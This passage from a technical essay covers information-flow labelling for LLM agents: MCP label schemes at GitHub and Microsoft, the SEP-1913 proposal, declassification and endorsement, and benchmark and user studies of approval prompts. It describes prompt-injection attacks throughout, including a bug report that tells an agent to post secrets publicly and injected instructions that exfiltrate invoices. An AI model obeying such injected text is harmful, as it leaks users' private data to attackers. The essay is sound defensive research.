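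Microsoft's description of the feature, unlike GitHub's, counts issues in private repositories as trusted. GitHub's stricter rule is safer when a collaborator pastes a customer's email into an issue.

The server gives each result a single label, even if the result contains 30 issues. According to the documentation, per-item labels would be misleading because the whole result enters the agent's context as one block, and the agent can then copy any part of it anywhere. Separate labels would help only if the client could keep the items apart, as FIDES does with variables.

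Even this simple scheme was easy to get wrong. *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) proposed the label for a search across several repositories. The first version labelled a search "public" when it matched one public and one private repository, and one of the accompanying tests required this wrong label. A colleague caught the mistake in review, and the version that GitHub adopted on 13 May labels a search "private" if any matching repository is private.

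A related change labelled the results of every repository search "public" because the user could already open them. But a repository the user can open is not necessarily open to everyone. The current documentation uses the joined label for both kinds of search.

If the server can't find out whether a repository is private, it sends no label, to avoid sending a wrong one. Omitting the label is safe only if the client treats unlabelled data as restricted. The Microsoft Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, treats the results of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). With that default, a temporary lookup failure could cause a client to treat a private file as public. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should switch to a stricter default.

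GitHub's first design also listed the people who could read each private repository. This took two extra requests per repository, so a search with results from 30 private repositories needed 60. The server now sends only the word "private", and the client looks up the current readers on GitHub when data is about to leave. This saves requests, but the client must record which repositories the data came from and needs permission to look up their readers.

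### Servers that send no labels

Microsoft has published a gateway, a program that sits between the client and the servers and adds labels for servers that don't provide them. For each tool, somebody has to describe the structure of the results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. A company could do this for its 20 most important tools, but *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) reports more than 16,000 registered MCP servers.

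Ntousakis's gateway, SAMOS, reduces the work by labelling tools instead of data. Each tool has one level, high or low, for what it reads and another for what it writes, and the gateway tracks the session's level. This works badly for a tool that reads files from both public and private repositories. The developer would have to make the tool return a label with each result, or split it into two tools.

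SAMOS also prevents a session from opening a private repository after it has read a public issue. This blocks the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub, but it would also stop an agent from using private notes to investigate a genuine bug report. Microsoft's rule allows that work and takes effect only when the agent tries to publish something.

Gateways can get some help from MCP's tool annotations, which have been part of the standard since March 2025. These are optional hints about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties. Microsoft suggests these rules for tools that have hints but no labels:

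| The tool's hints | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Only reads, closed world | Always allow |
| Only reads, open world | Allow if every argument is public |
| Can destroy data | Ask the user |

A web search only reads, but it sends the query to another company, so the query must not contain private information. The open-world hint doesn't separate the risk of reading outside content from the risk of sending data out. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes a proposal for a separate hint that marks tools able to send data out.

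The gateway can assume that a tool's result contains everything in the arguments. If Alex's agent sends Priya's email to a translation tool, the translation keeps the email's reader set even if the tool returns it without a label.

### What has shipped

Most of this software is available, but as an experiment.

| Software | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| MCP's tool annotations | Part of the standard, but optional |
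| Labels from GitHub's server | Sent only if the client's settings request them |
| Label checks in Copilot CLI | Experimental and off by default; cover selected GitHub tools and no other servers |
| FIDES in Agent Framework | Released on 20 May 2026 for Python, from version 1.3.0; marked experimental |
| Microsoft's gateway | Open source; supports selected tools for Microsoft's office services |

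Agent Framework requires the least work from developers. They label each source of data and state, for each tool, whether it accepts untrusted input and the highest confidentiality level it accepts. In Microsoft's example, these settings block an attack in which a stranger's bug report contains instructions for the agent to post secrets in a public comment. Invariant Labs demonstrated a very similar attack.

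Microsoft's Agent Framework uses the levels public, private and user identity, while Microsoft's MCP prototype can also use a list of readers. Even two projects from the same company therefore need a way to translate between their labels.

### SEP-1913, a proposed standard

MCP's developers discuss changes to the standard as numbered proposals, or SEPs. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity to MCP itself. Morrow summarised it in November 2025 in a code change linked to another proposal, SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*. A server could attach these fields to its results:

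| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | How sensitive the data is: low, medium or high |
| `privateHint` | Whether the data is private |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the data involves outside parties |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | Whether there are signs of an attack |
| `attribution` | Where the data came from |

Clients could send similar fields with their calls, so that a tool receives the labels of the data it works on. Unlike GitHub's server, SEP-1913 allows a separate label for each item in a mixed result, such as a list of search hits.

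Dumbris describes how the labels build up. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes-or-no hint stays on once any result turns it on, and attribution accumulates. If a session has sensitivity s, private hint p and sources A, and a new result has s′, p′ and A′, the session's label becomes

(max(s, s′), p ∨ p′, A ∪ A′)

This is the join in another notation. After Alex's agent reads a caterer's public menu and then Priya's figures, the session is labelled highly sensitive and private, and its source list includes both. Reading the menu again doesn't change the labels or the list.

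The client has to keep this record. GitHub (2026) announced that MCP would remove sessions from the protocol on 28 July, so a server can no longer rely on the protocol to connect one call with the next. The client is also better placed to keep the record, because it receives results from every server, while each server handles only its own.

SEP-1913's levels would not keep Priya's figures from Marco. *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, by gyorgy, gives the example of a rule that keeps private data away from open-world tools. A chat tool that reaches only colleagues is not an open-world tool, so the rule would let the agent send Marco the figures. To prevent that, the label would need a reader set, which SEP-1913's summary doesn't include.

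Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists SEP-1913 as a draft. The charter leaves open whether results should have annotations, and most of SEP-1913 depends on the answer. A Python kit for trying out the proposal, kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, adds categories such as health, financial and login data.

### Hints and guarantees

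A server can send false labels. MCP's developers argued about this when they added the tool annotations, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, asked what a client could do with information it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display name. The developers compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how far to rely on them.

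The post proposes asking whether any new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint, such as a display name, is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A contract is useful only when it is true, so the post argues that it belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it, such as the authorisation layer. A label that determines whether private data may leave is a contract by this test. gyorgy makes the same objection to SEP-1913, which would let honest servers describe their data more fully but would not expose dishonest ones.

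The objection is right about labels that loosen a restriction, but weaker for labels that tighten one. A hostile server gains a lot by calling its text trusted, since the text might then trigger a payment. It gains little by calling the text untrusted. A client can therefore join the server's label with a default of its own and with the labels of the arguments it sent:

ℓ(result) = ℓ(server's label) ⊔ ℓ(default) ⊔ ℓ(arguments)

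An unknown server would be untrusted by default. Its labels can add restrictions but can't remove any. False restrictions can still obstruct Alex's work, as they can in an email, but they don't leak anything.

For a server that Alex's company runs, the default can be "trusted" and "public", so the server's own label applies. The company has reason to believe that label because it controls the server. The MCP post recommends this kind of graduated trust, but adds that in practice most clients trust any server the user has installed.

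Cautious defaults work only if clients apply them. Under MCP's standard, a tool without annotations is presumed able to change or destroy data and to deal with outsiders, but according to a draft of the March post quoted by Dumbris, many clients "don't actually follow the worst-case presumption". Many servers send no annotations, so a client that followed the presumption would constantly ask for confirmation.

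Signed statements help a client decide which servers to trust. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a system in which a server publishes a signed document stating the highest level of data it may handle. Before using any tool, the client checks several things:

1. The signature matches a key on the client's own list of accepted signers.
2. That signer is allowed to vouch for the level in the document.
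3. The level is at least as high as the task requires.
4. If the document lists permitted web addresses, the server's address is among them.

The client also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. Metere's company built the system so that its agent could use Google's mail server, which publishes no such document. The list still protects the mailbox because it includes searching and drafting but not deleting. If an injected instruction calls for a deletion, the client refuses before it contacts Google.

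The signature shows who vouched for the server, but it doesn't show that each label the server sends is correct. Metere acknowledges that the system can't stop an admitted server from misusing the tools it is allowed to offer. A server could also change a tool's definition after the client has approved it. In *MCPS*, Sharif (2026) proposes signing every message and protecting tool definitions against such changes.

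The company that runs a gateway sets the labels, so it doesn't have to rely on the server's own claims. The gateway can also observe what a tool does and, as Dumbris suggests, infer hints that the server's developer left out, such as that the tool changes files. If a server's hints change between sessions, the gateway can flag this as suspicious. But it can't observe what a remote server does with the data it receives, so the company has to rely on a contract with the server's owner or not send the data.

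### Translating labels between organisations

An accurate label can still be misunderstood elsewhere. Suppose Alex's company labels its event plans "Internal" and sends them to a partner company. The partner's software also has an "Internal" level, which lets all of the partner's staff read a document, so a different group of people can now read the plans.

Metere's system lets each organisation keep its own names for levels and compares their ranks instead. These are three of the ranks in its built-in scales:

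| Rank | General | US government | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal | Controlled unclassified information | Internal |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential | Protected health information |
| 3 | Restricted | Secret | Sensitive health information |

Software can compare ranks reliably only within one scale, because a defence contractor cleared for secret documents has no right to a hospital's psychiatric records. The scales for regulated sectors therefore also have compartments, such as mental health or genetics, which restrict data by subject.

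A translation t from one company's labels to another's is safe for confidentiality if, for every label ℓ,

readers(t(ℓ)) ⊆ readers(ℓ)

This means the new label may admit only people the old one admitted. If the partner has no such label, Alex's company shouldn't send the data unless someone decides to let more people read it. Here both companies would have to agree on a named group, such as the six people planning the event. They would also need a shared way to identify those people, because the reader lists in Microsoft's example contain internal account numbers, which another company's directory can't match to anyone.

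Translating a label back and forth can make it stricter. Suppose Alex's company has the levels Public, Internal and Confidential, and the partner has only Public and Restricted. Restricted admits the same six people, all of whom may read both Internal and Confidential plans. A seating plan leaves as Internal and becomes Restricted at the partner. When it returns, Restricted could stand for either Internal or Confidential, so the safe translation is Confidential. The companies can avoid this by keeping the original label, and the name of the company that set it, alongside the translated one. Alex's software can then restore Internal if a signature shows that neither the text nor the original label has changed.

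Integrity labels are harder to translate, because organisations differ in whom and what they trust. The partner may mark a bank account number as trusted because its own accountant entered it. To Alex's company, the accountant is an outsider, and the partner's rules for checking account numbers may be lax. The better option is for the partner to send the provenance, such as who entered the number and when, so that Alex's company can decide for itself whether to trust the number. If the partner doesn't want to name its accountant, it can send the accountant's role instead.

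### Handing work to an agent that ignores labels

Splitting work between agents can undo limits that hold for each agent separately. Rotalabs describes one agent that may read financial data and another that may send email, with neither allowed to do both. If the first agent can give a task to the second, together they can send the data out. A label on the task would prevent this, but only if the receiving agent's software reads and enforces it.

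If Alex's software can't tell whether another agent enforces labels, it should assume that the agent may pass on anything it gets. Let S be the reader set of the data and P the set of people the other agent could send it to. The software may hand over the data only if

P ⊆ S

An agent that can write to any email address could send the data to anyone, so it may receive only public data. An agent that can write only to Alex and Priya may receive Priya's figures even if it does not recognise labels, because it cannot leak them. This check assumes that Alex's company controls the other agent's tools or can confirm what they are, since the agent's description of itself is only another hint.

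A partner could offer better evidence by proving which rules its software runs. The Agentic AI Foundation describes cMCP, an open-source program that checks each tool call inside an isolated part of a computer's hardware and produces a signed record. The record includes a fingerprint of the rules, so Alex's company could confirm that the partner's software used the agreed ones. The Foundation warns that some trust is still necessary, citing a device costing less than $1,000 that attackers can attach to a computer's memory.

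Whatever the other agent sends back should count as untrusted and keep the restrictions of the data that Alex's agent sent. Otherwise an agent could remove the label from a confidential document by asking another agent to copy the document.

The safest handover contains only what the task needs. Suppose Alex's agent gives Thursday's menu to the caterer's booking agent, which can write to anyone. The original request includes the guests' names, their allergies and the reason for the lunch. The caterer needs to know only that there will be 40 people and that one can't eat nuts. But the allergy comes from Tomas's private message to Alex, so the label stops the agent from sending it, even without his name, until somebody decides that the caterer may have it.

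## Changing a label on purpose, and what labels cost

Tomas's message about the nut allergy has the reader set {Alex, Tomas}. Nothing the agent makes from it can have the caterer as a reader, because a join only removes readers. Similarly, an untrusted email stays untrusted however often the agent summarises it. *APPA* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, argues that labels that can only become more restrictive leave agents stuck partway through their work.

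There are two deliberate exceptions. Declassification lets additional readers see a piece of data, as when Tomas agrees that the caterer may know about the allergy. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Suppose an email gives a new account number for the caterer, and Alex confirms it by calling the caterer on the phone number in last year's contract. The software can then endorse that account number for Thursday's payment, while the rest of the email stays untrusted.

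Many systems would be useless without such exceptions. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give two examples: publishing the average of a secret list of salaries, and a login page telling a user that a password guess was wrong. They sort the rules for releasing secrets by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system, and when. A rule that covers only one of these can fail. For instance, a shop might let its log record up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, four purchases reveal all 16.

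### Robust declassification

That attack works because someone untrusted controls the release. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, study a property that rules it out. A system's declassification is *robust* if attackers can affect neither what information it releases nor whether it releases any. Take this line of code:

```
if requested: public_note = declassify(secret)
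```

An attacker who can set `requested` controls whether the line releases anything, and one who can copy other data into `secret` controls what it releases. The line is robust only if attackers can do neither. In a robust system, an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches, so a designer can check the intended releases without imagining every attack.

For an agent, this means untrusted data must not influence the decision to release a secret. If Alex writes "Tell the caterer that one guest can't eat nuts", the agent may do so. If the agent gets the idea from a line in the caterer's email asking for guests' medical details, it has to ask Alex first.

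Strict robustness forbids some harmless arrangements. Myers and colleagues describe a seller who offers two confidential documents and lets the buyer pick one. The buyer is untrusted and decides what the seller releases, but the seller doesn't mind which document it is. They solve this by endorsing only the buyer's choice. Alex could similarly let the caterer ask for either the number of guests or the starting time.

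### The reply to Marco

Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages applies robust declassification by running several tests in order and stopping at the first conclusive result. Suppose the agent has read the whole inbox, including the stranger's email, and is about to reply to Marco in a channel whose only members are Alex and Marco.

| Test | If it passes | The reply to Marco |
|---|---|---|
| Is the context trusted? | Allow | No, because of the stranger's email |
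| May every member of the channel read the content? | Allow | No, because only Alex may |
| Can the software list the members who may not? | Ask, and name them | Yes, so it asks Alex about Marco |
| None of the above | Refuse | Not reached |

If the stranger never wrote and the company trusts mail from colleagues, the first test still lets the agent send Marco the figures. That release is robust because no attacker influenced it. Robust declassification protects against manipulation, but not against an agent's own poor judgement. A company could guard against poor judgement by applying the second test unless Alex's request names both the recipient and the information.

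The policy also has the software ask Alex, although the figures came from Priya. Alex can see whether the reply makes sense, but Priya knows why she left Marco out. When an author has set an explicit restriction, the software could ask the author instead.

### Ten approvals or one endorsement

Kolluri and colleagues compare two ways of asking the user for approval. An agent has to complete ten to-do items from a harmless email labeled untrusted, and each item requires a tool that only a trusted context may call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent completes all ten items without asking again.

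If a text leads to n consequential actions, the user must therefore either approve each action or endorse the text once. Endorsement means fewer questions for the user when n is more than one, but an unnecessary question when n is zero. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, estimates n in advance. In one test, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link from an email. Prudentia planned no consequential actions, so it read the untrusted text and finished the task without asking the user for an endorsement or approval.

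Endorsing the list makes Alex responsible for everything in it. Unlike an approval, which covers one action that Alex can see, an endorsement covers whatever the text leads the agent to do, so the agent will also carry out an eleventh item if someone has slipped one in. The agent will also trust the text's claims, including any false account number. Alex should read the whole text before endorsing it, and the endorsement needs the same limits as any other delegation to a document.

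One endorsement should not lead to another. The list might tell the agent to follow the instructions on a web page, and the agent could then try to endorse those instructions too. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby and colleagues propose marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse anything that already has the mark.

Prudentia can't request a blanket declassification. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether a release is proper depends heavily on the situation. If Alex relabelled Priya's figures as public to send them to the finance director, the agent could later send them to Marco. Approving only that message avoids this.

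### Two measures of autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent relies on its user. Let vᵢ be the number of times the agent needs a person's permission during task i, and n the number of tasks.

total approvals = sum of vᵢ over the completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes alone, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with no limit on how often it can ask.

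Here are five invented tasks for three versions of Alex's agent. One asks before every consequential action, one asks only when a label check fails, and one can also request endorsements.

| Task | Always asks | Labels | Labels and endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox for Alex | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book a room and invite the team | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay the caterer's invoice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do ten items from an outsider's email | 10 | 10 | 1 |
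| Rebook a cancelled train | Fails after 3 | Fails after 3 | Fails after 3 |
| **Total approvals** | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| **TCR@0** | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **TCR@1** | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **TCR@∞** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The ten-item email accounts for most of the first two totals but counts as only one task in TCR@k. The total also excludes requests made during failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by completing fewer tasks. The two measures are best read together.

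### Prudentia on AgentDojo and WASP

Prudentia uses the labels and hidden variables of FIDES, but also shows the model the label of its context and the policy for each tool. Before revealing a hidden variable, the model has to explain why this is necessary and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

Kolluri and colleagues compared it with three other agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action. The second is a version of the basic agent that adds labels and asks only when a check fails. The third is FIDES. Each cell gives the total approvals, then TCR@0.

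| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 59.4; 28.0% | 48.2; 24.3% | 48.6; 32.8% | 52.0; 35.1% |
| Basic with labels | 39.4; 38.4% | 32.4; 35.5% | 34.6; 42.5% | 40.4; 43.4% |
| FIDES | 7.8; 50.3% | 18.8; 50.1% | 36.8; 53.2% | 41.3; 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 23.8; 42.5% | 16.4; 59.1% | 19.2; 59.4% | 7.3; 72.7% |

Labels alone reduced the approvals by a fifth to a third without changing which tasks the basic agent completed. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 80% of the benchmark's 97 tasks and needed about one approval for every 11 of them. The basic agent completed 72% and needed about three approvals for every four tasks.

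With GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model of the four, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures. Planning around the labels seems to require a capable model, which is encouraging because current models are much stronger than GPT-5. FIDES's low total with GPT-4o is partly misleading, because FIDES completed only 56% of the tasks even with unlimited approvals, compared with 72% for the basic agent.

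The planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels, depending on the type of task, and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia. Even the higher cost is far less than a minute of Alex's time is worth.

On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use imitation GitLab and Reddit websites, attackers hijacked the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never hijacked Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks in every comparison and needed no approvals, while the basic agent needed one to four per task. FIDES did about as well as Prudentia. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading anything untrusted, so results on harder tasks would probably not be as good.

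### Why labels looked more expensive

Earlier papers, including those on FIDES and CaMeL, reported that agents completed fewer tasks when labels were used. Kolluri and colleagues point out that these papers measured the protected agent at TCR@0, where any action that fails a check ends the task, but measured the unprotected agent at TCR@∞, as if a person were there to approve every action. The GPT-5 results show how much this difference in measurement matters.

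| Approvals allowed | Basic agent | FIDES | Apparent effect of FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited for basic, none for FIDES | 72.3% | 57.1% | Loses 15 points |
| None for either | 35.1% | 57.1% | Gains 22 points |
| Unlimited for both | 72.3% | 78.9% | Gains 7 points |

This correction is fair if the alternative to labels is an agent that asks a person to approve its actions, but many agents no longer do. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August, an automated classifier, instead of the user, would review each action in new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Labels may well lead to more questions than such an agent would ask. The case for labels then depends on their guarantees, since a classifier can miss an attack.

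Newer measurements confirm that system design matters a great deal. *Flowsh* (November 2026) describes a command shell that tracks labels. In an experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an agent with simple label checks had 33.4 approval requests denied for each task it completed, compared with 2.1 with Flowsh.

Runs that involved untrusted data still often failed. In a separate test on office-style tasks, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Most of the failures came from a blocked network request or a tool call that needed approval. In one, the agent took a meeting date from an email that the invitees couldn't read, then asked the user to confirm the date instead of sending the invitation. The user could have fixed this with a single declassification.

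*APPA* tries to avoid such dead ends by giving the agent a permitted way to continue after a failed check. It reports that agents completed 64% to 91% of their tasks and that no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

### Whether people approve correctly

Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve the actions a task needs and reject those that come from an attack. They leave the design of the approval requests to future work, and warn that frequent requests make people careless. Recent studies suggest that users make these decisions much less reliably than the paper assumes.

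Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier does better. But even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

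Labels make it possible to ask less often, and the decline over a session is a reason to do so. But asking less often is not enough, because the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. People who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, saw 40% fewer approval requests but blocked only 39.6% of the seven.

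One reason is that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Fatigue can't explain the difference, because they had fewer requests. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the request, but it suggests that asking people less often doesn't automatically improve their decisions.

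Users also give poor answers when permission requests are poorly designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request displayed a command without explaining its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it can allow any code in the file to run. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the only alternative many commercial agents offer is an automated reviewer that users can barely control.

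### What a request should show

A user can't always judge an action by looking at it alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted and the file name looks harmless, so only the file's history shows that something is wrong.

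They propose four rules for such requests. For the reply to Marco, Alex would see:

1. Alex's original instruction, word for word.
2. The exact message and recipient, taken from the software's own record and not from the agent's description. If either changes afterwards, the software asks again.
3. The consequence in one sentence: "This reply uses Priya's email, which Marco is not allowed to read."
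4. Links to the emails behind that sentence, with a note of anything the software couldn't trace.

A request for endorsement covers more, so it should show the whole text (including any hidden parts), who wrote it, and which actions the agent expects to take because of it.

Hossain and colleagues tested their design on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
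|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by the four rules | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the danger depended on several linked steps. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than Alex would be in everyday work. Even so, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

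*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error among the things a secure design must allow for. If a label check only ever prompts a person to decide, it protects only as well as that person decides. Software should therefore refuse outright when the rule is clear. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions without asking anyone, one small model carried out 6 harmful actions in 120 attacks, down from 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104.

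Questions are more useful when the person has information the software lacks, such as whether Tomas minds the caterer knowing about his allergy. Claude Code's automatic mode doesn't let users approve the most dangerous actions. It is designed never to send code or secrets outside, and a user who wants to do so has to leave that mode or run the command personally. Alex's company could treat payments to an unconfirmed account the same way, so that the agent would refuse and Alex would have to log in to the bank to make the payment.
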